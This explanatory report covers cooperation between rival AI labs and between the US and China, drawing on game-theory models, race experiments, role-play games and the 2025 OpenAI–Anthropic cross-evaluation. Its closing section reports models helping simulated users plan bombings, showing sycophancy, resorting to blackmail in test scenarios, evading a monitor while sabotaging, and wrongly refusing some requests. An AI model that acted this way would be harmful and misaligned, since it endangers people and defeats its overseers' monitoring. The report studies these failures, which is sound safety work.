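# Cooperation Between Rival AI Developers and States That Distrust Each Other

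## What rivals can cooperate on, and why distrust gets in the way

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems sometimes test each other's models, exchange warnings or sell each other computing power. The governments of the United States and China, which compete over the same technology, have begun to talk about its dangers. In nearly all these arrangements, each party also prepares for the other to cheat or pull ahead, and those preparations affect how far they cooperate.

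In one week of November 2026, the United States tightened limits on China's access to AI chips and discussed cooperation on AI with China's president. On Monday the 16th, as President Donald Trump was leaving for China, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that made it harder for Chinese companies to reach the most advanced AI chips through data centres in third countries, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The rule took effect that Thursday, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The same day, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep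 humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The parties and what they can trade

The parties are a few frontier developers and two governments, those of the United States and China. A frontier developer, often called a lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI. The governments' role could grow if anyone tries to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the first such project would need so many resources that only rich states with labs, data centres and chip plants under their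 control could undertake it. Katzke and Futerman think the United States is uniquely well placed and that China may be able to compete. The leading party, or leader, is the one that is ahead in capability or controls something its rivals need.

Labs can show each other test results, or let a competitor probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Governments can compare their testing methods, and Bessent expected American and Chinese officials to do so at talks around the Shenzhen summit, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. Whoever opens a model to a rival gets a second opinion on its safety but also gives the rival a good idea of its weaknesses.

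Rivals can also warn each other about incidents. Suppose an AI system run by an American company accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials will probably react more calmly if Washington tells them within the hour than if they discover the intrusion themselves. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but by mid-November the emergency mechanism for such warnings was not yet working. Warning a rival also has a drawback, since it reveals what the sender's systems can do and where the sender lost control of them.

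Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A lab that is short of compute may rent some from a competitor, and a government may allow or forbid chip sales to a rival country. The supplier earns money and gains leverage over the customer, but also strengthens a competitor.

The parties could also limit training itself, for instance by promising not to train a model above a certain size for a year. This is the hardest thing to agree on, because a party that keeps the promise while its rival breaks it loses a year, and may learn of the breach only when the rival's new model comes out.

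In all of these areas, each party fears that the other will overtake it, copy it, or lie about what it does in private. One way to copy a rival's model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. These fears grow with the stakes, which is one reason to begin with small things. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made this point about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, saying that an easy subject gives both sides results to show and can build trust, whereas AI and chip controls are contentious. But an easy agreement is weak evidence of good faith, because a party that means to cheat later would sign it too.

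### Three ways to describe the problem

Discussions of cooperation between rivals usually borrow terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One such term is "defect," which means to break or secretly evade a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. For example, two labs might each finish a new model and promise each other three more months of safety tests. If one lab keeps its promise, the other can win its customers by launching early. If one lab launches early, the other loses customers by waiting. Both labs therefore launch early, although each would have preferred that both wait. The political scientist Robert Jervis notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that defection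 is the only rational choice if the parties play once, but not if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely. Labs release models several times a year, so their game is closer to the repeated kind.

A **stag hunt** is a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too, but does badly if it cooperates alone. In the story by Rousseau that gives the game its name, hunters who all hold their posts will catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag. Two governments face a similar choice if both believe that a superintelligence could escape the control of whoever builds it. Both would most like nobody to build one, and neither wants to cheat on a partner who is holding back, since winning alone would bring the same danger. But the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other builds, so a government that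 doubts its partner will start building. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices such doubts makes the others more likely to expect him to defect, and so more likely to defect themselves.

A **security dilemma** arises when steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Jervis contrasts it with life inside a country, where a man can put bars on his windows without alarming honest neighbours. Britain, however, needed its navy to keep shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Suppose an American agency trains a model to find flaws in the software of American power stations so that engineers can repair them. The model can find flaws in Chinese power stations just as well. Chinese officials can't see which use the Americans have in mind, so they train a model of their own. The Americans take that as proof of hostile intent,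 even though neither government wanted to attack.

The terms of an agreement should depend on whether the parties think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A lab that sees a prisoner's dilemma will be tempted to cheat even a partner it fully trusts, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, or the prospect of future business that a cheat would lose. In a stag hunt, neither side gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but each fears that the other won't cooperate. Good enough evidence that the other side is keeping its word may then be sufficient.

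Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They grant the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that three dangers follow. A rival that saw the project coming would see it as a threat to its existence and might sabotage or attack it. A state that lost control of its superintelligence would itself face a system strong enough to defeat any army. And if people did control the system, they would hold so much power at home that democracy would probably not survive. If all this holds, both states should prefer mutual restraint to racing, and each will race only if it expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that the race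 is a stag hunt once the parties account for the risks of racing and the benefits of cooperation.

The argument's weakness is that it depends heavily on what governments believe. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that felt sure it could control its system, and finish before anyone interfered, would prefer winning alone to any other outcome, and would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Most rivalry over AI is also about something less than superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in US politics aims at a general technological advantage over China, and that this need not include a race to superintelligence. In the ordinary contest for customers, chips and military uses, getting ahead does bring benefits. So the same two parties may be in a stag hunt over the most extreme systems and in a prisoner's dilemma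 over the rest. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help to keep the two games separate. That seems doubtful if companies pursue superintelligence in the same data centres where they train commercial products.

People can also misjudge a rivalry by overlooking one of its possible outcomes. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes something similar in AI policy, where governments that see a zero-sum race all say they support "responsible AI" but then delay or weaken concrete constraints. One of its examples is a set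 of risk reports under a G7 agreement. The reports stayed voluntary so that no country would hold back its own industry.

These games are simplifications, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither is, as a rule, a good model of how conflict arises between states that have no authority above them. Real rivals do watch each other, respond to each other's moves and bargain over several matters at once. But at least the distinction between temptation and fear as reasons to defect still holds, and it is worth drawing in any real case.

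Jervis also lists what makes cooperation more likely in both games: larger gains when everyone cooperates, smaller losses from being cheated, smaller gains from cheating, greater harm when everyone defects, and more confidence in the other side. He gives most weight to the loss from being cheated. A state that can survive a broken promise can wait to see what the other does instead of defecting first out of fear. He recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the US had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. In the extreme case, a state that is cheated may lose its sovereignty. A lab that is cheated loses customers and perhaps its independence, and it can go to court, which states mostly can't. Labs are therefore probably less motivated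 by fear than states are, and more by temptation.

### Leverage, hedging and the leader's problem

Leverage is the power to change a rival's choice by granting or withholding something it needs. The United States has it through advanced chips, and China through critical minerals such as rare earths. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions while China keeps exporting minerals. A lab with spare data centres has the same kind of power over a lab without them. Leverage can secure cooperation that goodwill would not, but it also gives the rival a reason to find another supplier.

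Hedging means cooperating while maintaining one's own capability and options in case the other side breaks its word. The term comes from finance, and in international relations it came to describe how smaller states avoid choosing between great powers. In *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, Kuik studied how Malaysia and Singapore responded to a stronger China between 1990 and 2005. Both traded with China and drew it into regional institutions, while keeping military ties with other powers as a precaution. They neither balanced against China, by arming and forming alliances against it, nor bandwagoned with it, by accepting a subordinate place in return for rewards. Kuik calls their approach a strategy that "aims for the best and prepares for the worst", and says a policy must do both to count as hedging. In *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), he calls hedging the usual behaviour of states that are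 not great powers when the future is uncertain.

Great powers also hedge against each other. In *Strategic hedging and the future of Asia‐pacific stability*, Medeiros (2005) described the United States and China as each engaging the other while modernising its forces and strengthening its security ties with Asian states. He warned that this could tip into open rivalry unless both managed it carefully. In its 2006 National Security Strategy, the US government wrote openly of encouraging China to make the right choices "while we hedge against other possibilities" (quoted in Pacific Forum's *Understanding “hedging” in Asia-Pacific security*). Gonzalez-Pujol (2024) explains in *Theorising the Hedging Strategy* that scholars still disagree about what counts as hedging, but he accepts that it can make other states feel less secure when they misread it.

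A leader's hedging is especially likely to be misread in that way. Malaysia can hedge without frightening China, because nothing Malaysia holds in reserve could defeat China. A leader in AI can risk cooperating because its lead is large enough that one broken promise will not ruin it. But it hedges by keeping or widening that lead, which can look to the follower like a bid for permanent dominance. Jervis argued that a state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can use that safety to exploit them, and that if it would lose little when cooperation fails, the others have no leverage over it. They arm themselves, and cooperation becomes less likely. He thought a state was best placed if it would suffer little when its partner cheated but a great deal, over time, if cooperation broke down. By that reasoning, China's control of critical minerals may help cooperation a little,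 since it gives the United States something to lose.

Those leading in AI sometimes make it easy for followers to assume the worst. Katzke and Futerman cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei presents this as a defence of democracy, but a planner in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably see it as a threat. Similarly, the Commerce Department said the November chip rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, while a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused the United States of suppressing Chinese industry.

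Five questions make it possible to compare one arrangement between rivals with another:

1. What do the parties share or limit? A warning, a test result, a shipment of chips and a cap on training put very different amounts at risk.
2. Who leads, and in what? One party may have the better models while another owns the data centres or the minerals.
3. How does each side hedge, and what does the hedge look like from the other side?
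4. How would anyone notice cheating? For some promises a rival's public releases are evidence enough. Others need inspectors, or nobody would know.
5. What happened? Some arrangements hold for years, some lapse without an announcement, and some end when one party walks out.

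## What models and experiments say about cooperation in a race

Two labs that could each gain by breaking a promise may still keep it if they expect to go on dealing with each other and cheating would be detected quickly. The more a lab could gain by cheating, the faster detection has to be. A short calculation from game theory shows how fast, and also why cooperation can break down when a race seems close to its end, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

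### How quickly cheating must come to light

Suppose two labs promise each other to test every new model for three months before release, and each release cycle is one round of a game. A lab earns R in a round when both keep the promise, P when both break it, and T, the temptation payoff, when it alone breaks it. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each lab warns that once it discovers cheating, it will never keep the promise again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim.

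Let d be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a dollar next round counts as 90 cents now, and a dollar two rounds away as 81 cents. Let L be the number of rounds a lab can cheat before the other lab notices.

A lab that always keeps the promise earns R every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A lab that cheats earns T for L rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth (T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L)/(1 − d). Keeping the promise pays at least as well as cheating when

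d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the illustrative values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating is detected after one round, the promise holds as long as d is at least 0.50. If detection takes four rounds, d must be at least 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. So labs that care only moderately about the future can keep a promise when cheating is detected after one release cycle, but not when it stays hidden for four.

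A race can also end, for instance because one side wins outright, and after that nobody can punish anybody. Let h be the chance that this happens in any given round, and suppose the labs would otherwise put a weight of 0.95 on the next round. Then d = 0.95(1 − h). With L = 4 and a 5% chance of an ending each round, d^4 is 0.66, above the 0.5 needed for the promise to hold. The promise fails once the chance exceeds about 11%. At 15%, for example, d^4 is 0.43.

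Faster detection offsets much of this. At a 15% chance of an ending per round, detecting cheating after three rounds instead of four gives a value of 0.53, which is just enough to deter it. If cheating is detected after one round, the promise holds until the chance of an ending reaches about 47% per round. These figures are again illustrations, but the general pattern is that the nearer the parties think the finish is, the sooner they need to be able to detect cheating.

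The calculation assumes that the end of the race affects both labs equally, but in a real race the lab that is ahead at the finish may take a prize, which makes cheating in the last rounds more attractive. It also assumes that nobody mistakes honest behaviour for cheating. Under Grim, one false alarm ends cooperation for good, and even the lab that retaliates then earns 1 a round instead of 3. Finally, the calculation leaves out accidents that hit both labs. If cutting corners can cause such a disaster, cheating is less attractive than the formula implies.

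Economists have started to build such dangers into their models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Pacing, a deliberate slowdown that lets safety work keep up, is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This fits the role of L above, since a firm that can hide its progress can cheat for longer.

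### What a hedge does to each side

In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat a partner who cooperates, so each side's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will cooperate. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A government that thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 4p from cooperating and 3p + 2(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 2/3.

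The leader could hedge, for example by keeping a reserve of computing power to switch on if the follower broke its word. The hedge would raise the leader's payoff from cooperating alone from 0 to 1 and lower its threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, making it more willing to cooperate.

But the follower may see that the same reserve would leave it worse off than before if the leader broke its word. If the follower's payoff from cooperating alone drops from 0 to −2, its threshold for cooperating rises to 4/5. Suppose each side is 70% confident in the other. Both would cooperate without the reserve, but with it, only the leader would. The leader might then conclude that the follower had never meant to cooperate, when the leader's own precaution had changed the follower's mind.

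A hedge is worse still if it makes betrayal more profitable for the leader as well as limiting the damage from being betrayed. If the reserve also raises the leader's payoff from defecting on a cooperator from 3 to 3.5, the leader's threshold goes back up to 2/3. The leader is then no more willing to cooperate than it was without the reserve, and the reserve has still frightened the follower.

Nobody has measured these payoffs for real labs or states. *Against racing to AGI*, which uses similar payoff tables, warns readers to rely only on the order of the outcomes. That order determines whether a game is a stag hunt, but the thresholds also depend on the sizes of the payoffs. The figures 2/3 and 4/5 therefore show the direction of a hedge's effect and shouldn't be taken as estimates.

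### Five things that make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the same kind of comparison to AI companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper defines cooperating as maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while competing on everything else. A company cooperates if it expects to do better by cooperating than by defecting, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. Its choice therefore depends on five factors, the same ones Jervis had listed for states. The last column below applies each factor to the stag hunt above, one at a time.

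| Factor | Meaning | Effect in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the other will cooperate | Confidence must exceed 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Raising 4 to 5 lowers the threshold to 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Raising 0 to 1 lowers it to 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Defecting on a cooperator pays less | Lowering 3 to 2 lowers it to 1/2 |
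| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse for everyone | Lowering 2 to 1 lowers it to 1/2 |

The four payoffs happen to have equal influence here because of the numbers chosen. But the low-advantage factor also determines which game is being played. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence that the other side will cooperate would be enough. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Liability law and fines can change the payoffs in the way a prisoner's dilemma requires, by reducing what a company gains from skimping on safety.

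Askell and colleagues also describe how a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival reason to trust it more in return, while visible distrust gives the rival reason to trust it less. They therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can stop one misreading from starting a spiral of distrust. They expect trouble when the front-runners are close, because a small betrayal could then decide who leads.

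Experience with self-regulation in other industries suggests that trust without enforcement is risky. The US chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear plant operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose real penalties.

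The analysis by Askell and colleagues assumes, perhaps wrongly, that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the pioneer's work and avoid its mistakes. If that held for AI, companies would have much less reason to cut corners for speed. The analysis also treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each side sees clearly what the other does. A company that tests for two months after promising three has defected a little, and its rival may not know how to respond.

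### Signals that a cheat would not send

Askell and colleagues take their idea of trust, as confidence that cooperation will be returned, from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Kydd explains how states reassure each other through costly signals. A state shows good intentions by doing something that a state with bad intentions would not do because it would lose too much.

Under the payoffs above, spending money is not enough to signal trustworthiness. An honest party that wins the other's trust moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which raises its payoff from 2 to 4. A party that plans to exploit that trust would raise its payoff from 2 to 5, so it has more to gain from seeming trustworthy. It would therefore pay any flat price that the honest party would pay, whether for an expensive summit or a large donation to safety research.

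A signal of good faith works when sending it would hurt a cheat more than an honest party. An honest lab that lets an outside assessor read its internal safety records loses some staff time and perhaps suffers some embarrassment, but a lab that was secretly breaking its promises would lose the advantage it hoped to gain by breaking them. Giving up the means of exploitation works in a similar way. A leader that places its reserve of chips under joint control loses little if it never meant to use them against the follower, and a great deal if it did. A leader can therefore rarely reassure a follower while keeping every hedge, because the follower is most reassured when the leader gives up the hedges that would be most useful for betrayal.

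### When knowing a rival's progress makes things worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, one of the first formal models of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that more information can be dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

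Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and cutting corners decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would want to move by itself, for three situations. In one, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. In another, each team knows only its own capability. In the last, every team knows everyone's. Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

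| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell where it stands would be giving up safety without knowing whether it needs to. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, so disaster is likely mainly when every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable both are. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, at least when µ is large, so this shared knowledge is more dangerous. But when skill and enmity both count for little, two teams that know each other's capabilities run less risk than two that know only their own.

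*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, suggests lowering enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, and reducing the number of teams by merging them. OpenAI promised something like a merger in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and start helping it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors that also favors fewer teams. It finds that when an industry with fixed resources is more fragmented, more of those resources go toward speed. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, however, the teams all choose their safety levels at the same time and only once, so no team can reward restraint or punish cheating.

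*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes another assumption of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, the weaker side has some chance of winning, which shrinks as a parameter called decisiveness rises. If one state is half a point ahead after both have chosen their safety levels, it wins about 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 95% at 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, the result approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues found.

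With this change, two states are usually safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Some discover that they are far apart and compete less. Others discover that they are close and cut corners, but cutting corners gains them little when luck plays a large part. The danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, this happens at a decisiveness of 6. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that states are safest, or at least no worse off, when they don't know their own capabilities, but no real lab or government can arrange that.

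They illustrate the argument with two historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind. But the Soviet Union never proved the claim, and the US Air Force, which believed it, pushed for a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. In the second case, the Soviet Union really was ahead, but only slightly, and showed it publicly by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The United States responded by hurrying its own satellite programme, and launched a satellite four months later.

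In these cases, governments spent more and moved faster, which is not quite the same as taking a greater risk of accidental disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose one case for each combination of information and distance, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

Whether a lab should publish how capable its models are may then depend on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, because everyone knows what to spend money on. Frontier models seem to fit this description, since labs largely scale up and refine methods that already work. If so, and if the leading labs are close, publishing exactly how capable each one's models are could make them hurry. This is compatible with the first calculation above, where quick detection saves cooperation, because detection concerns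 a rival's conduct rather than its capability. A lab might prove that it had kept to a training limit while revealing little about how good its models were. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a sudden jump in a rival's capability is often the first sign that it has cheated.

In another version of the model, the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its unfinished system. Both states then take less care, because each benefits from the other's precautions and leaves more of the work to it. This version seems closer to AI, where a lab in third place can still release a dangerous model.

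Other work examines how a state that is behind will act. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a similar deal, in which states known to be far behind give up weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. In such a deal the leader keeps its lead in the technology that worries everyone most, so the laggard has to believe that the help will continue.

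### Repeated games in the laboratory

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the most thoroughly tested games in economics. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices in 32 versions of the game. Pairs played for real money. After each round, the game continued with a probability that the players knew, which corresponds to d in the formula above. When a game ended, players started a new one, usually with a different partner, so they could learn from experience.

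In the first round of their first game, 34% of people cooperated in versions where, in theory, cooperation could not last, and 51% did in versions where it could. By the seventh game, the rates were 14% and 49%. People therefore responded to the prospect of future rounds roughly as the theory predicts, but mostly by learning to defect where cooperation could not last. Even where it could, about half did not cooperate.

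The formula leaves out the loss from being cheated because it assumes that the other side will cooperate until it sees cheating. Real players can't be sure of that, so Dal Bó and Fréchette use a stricter test. Under this test, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play Grim or to defect every time must do better by playing Grim than by always defecting. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, the minimum d rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the payoff for cooperating alone were −3, the minimum would be 0.75.

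By the seventh game, 56% of first moves were cooperative in versions that passed this stricter test and 16% in versions that failed it. By the fifteenth, the rates were 63% and 20%. Some versions that passed still produced little cooperation, and high rates appeared only where cooperation was worthwhile even with little confidence in the partner. The needed confidence falls quickly as the future grows more important, so a long horizon can make cooperation worthwhile between players who trust each other little. With the same illustrative payoffs, a player needs to be 50% sure of the partner at d = 0.6 but only about 6% sure at d = 0.9.

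The effect of a longer expected game on cooperation grew with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increased first-round cooperation by roughly 13 percentage points in people's first game, 39 in their seventh and 61 in their fifteenth. That is encouraging for labs, which meet the same rivals repeatedly, but much less so for two governments in a race to superintelligence, who would play that game once and have to get it right without practice.

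About 73% of the people in the data took part in experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped to run, although the two report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data. A larger limitation for AI is that everyone in these experiments saw their partner's choice after every round, so the experiments test only the case where L is 1. They don't cover four rounds of hidden cheating, the case in which a promise between labs is most fragile.

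### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a game closer to competition between AI developers. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The design follows a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety also move faster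 and carry the risk themselves.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict how they played. The results that gave the paper its title came from looking through the data afterwards, so they are weaker evidence.

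The clearest of those results is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players who were level and had just played Safe themselves, the odds were a little under twice as high. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being ahead was close to zero or slightly in the other direction. Winners played Unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected when unsafe play is faster.

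Fernández Domingos and Han state that their estimates don't isolate causal effects. A pair may come to play unsafely because each player copies the other, or because both preferred unsafe play from the start. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round did tend to keep choosing it.

The payoffs also differ from those of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round two unsafe players earned 2 each and two safe players earned 1 each, so mutual caution was worth something only because of the setback risk at the end. That risk fell on the player who took it, whereas the worst accidents in a real AI race would also harm the rival and the public. This might make people more careful, or it might make them careless if they thought others would suffer most of the harm. The experiment can't show which would happen.

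### Role-players

Role-playing games are less controlled and less quantitative than experiments, but they give players richer choices. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which participants play governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. The teams can make agreements, steal from each other, pass laws and go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer asked the three people who had led the games what they had seen.

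They remembered that companies usually raced each other. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation was hard, and it usually came about because governments nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other and deception was common. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or research secrets was among the most common events in the games.

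Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and a bloc that was losing frequently turned to military action to stop the winner from using its system. Katzke and Futerman expect this danger, among others, from a race to superintelligence, though players who had already heard similar arguments may simply have acted them out. The games that ended well nearly always involved coordination between parties with strong reasons to compete. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome would often require an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. In the terms used above, such a guarantee would raise the follower's payoff from cooperating when its rival does not, since it could lose the race and still keep its independence.

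These are recollections by people who designed or ran the game, with no count of how often each outcome occurred. The game was designed partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so every session centred on a race to a dangerous technology. It can show that intelligent people in those roles find plausible routes to deception and war, but not how often real governments would take them.

Both kinds of study also use individuals to stand in for organisations. A volunteer in a laboratory decides alone within seconds and risks a few dollars. A role-player can betray an ally and be on good terms with the same person that evening. An AI developer has a board, investors, lawyers and staff who may quit or talk to journalists, and a government has agencies that disagree with each other and elections that can replace its leaders. Involving more people makes cheating harder to keep secret, but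 changes of leadership make promises less reliable, because the people who made them may no longer be in charge when the temptation to break them comes.

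## Rival labs testing each other's models and sharing threat information

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Neither company promised to delay a product or limit its training, so neither could gain much by cheating. But each let a close competitor search its models for faults and publish what it found.

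### What the two companies tested and found

Anthropic's researchers tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI's researchers tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Both teams used an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters that sit outside its models and block dangerous requests, so the testers could see what the models themselves would do.

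*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. In the main test, one copy of Claude played a user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. Another copy scored the replies, nearly always without any indication of which model had written them. The testers had given the models standing instructions that encouraged them to help with harmful requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who wanted to build bombs, buy nuclear material or attack sporting events, usually after one direct request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but took more persuasion. On most tests o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models or better, although it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with under 1% for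 Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with the user.

Another test placed models in fictional situations that tempted them to do harm. In these, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had altered the situations for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with Claude's. The least flattering result for Anthropic came from a sabotage test, in which a model had to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to Claude being more capable overall in Anthropic's test software, which did not suit OpenAI's models.

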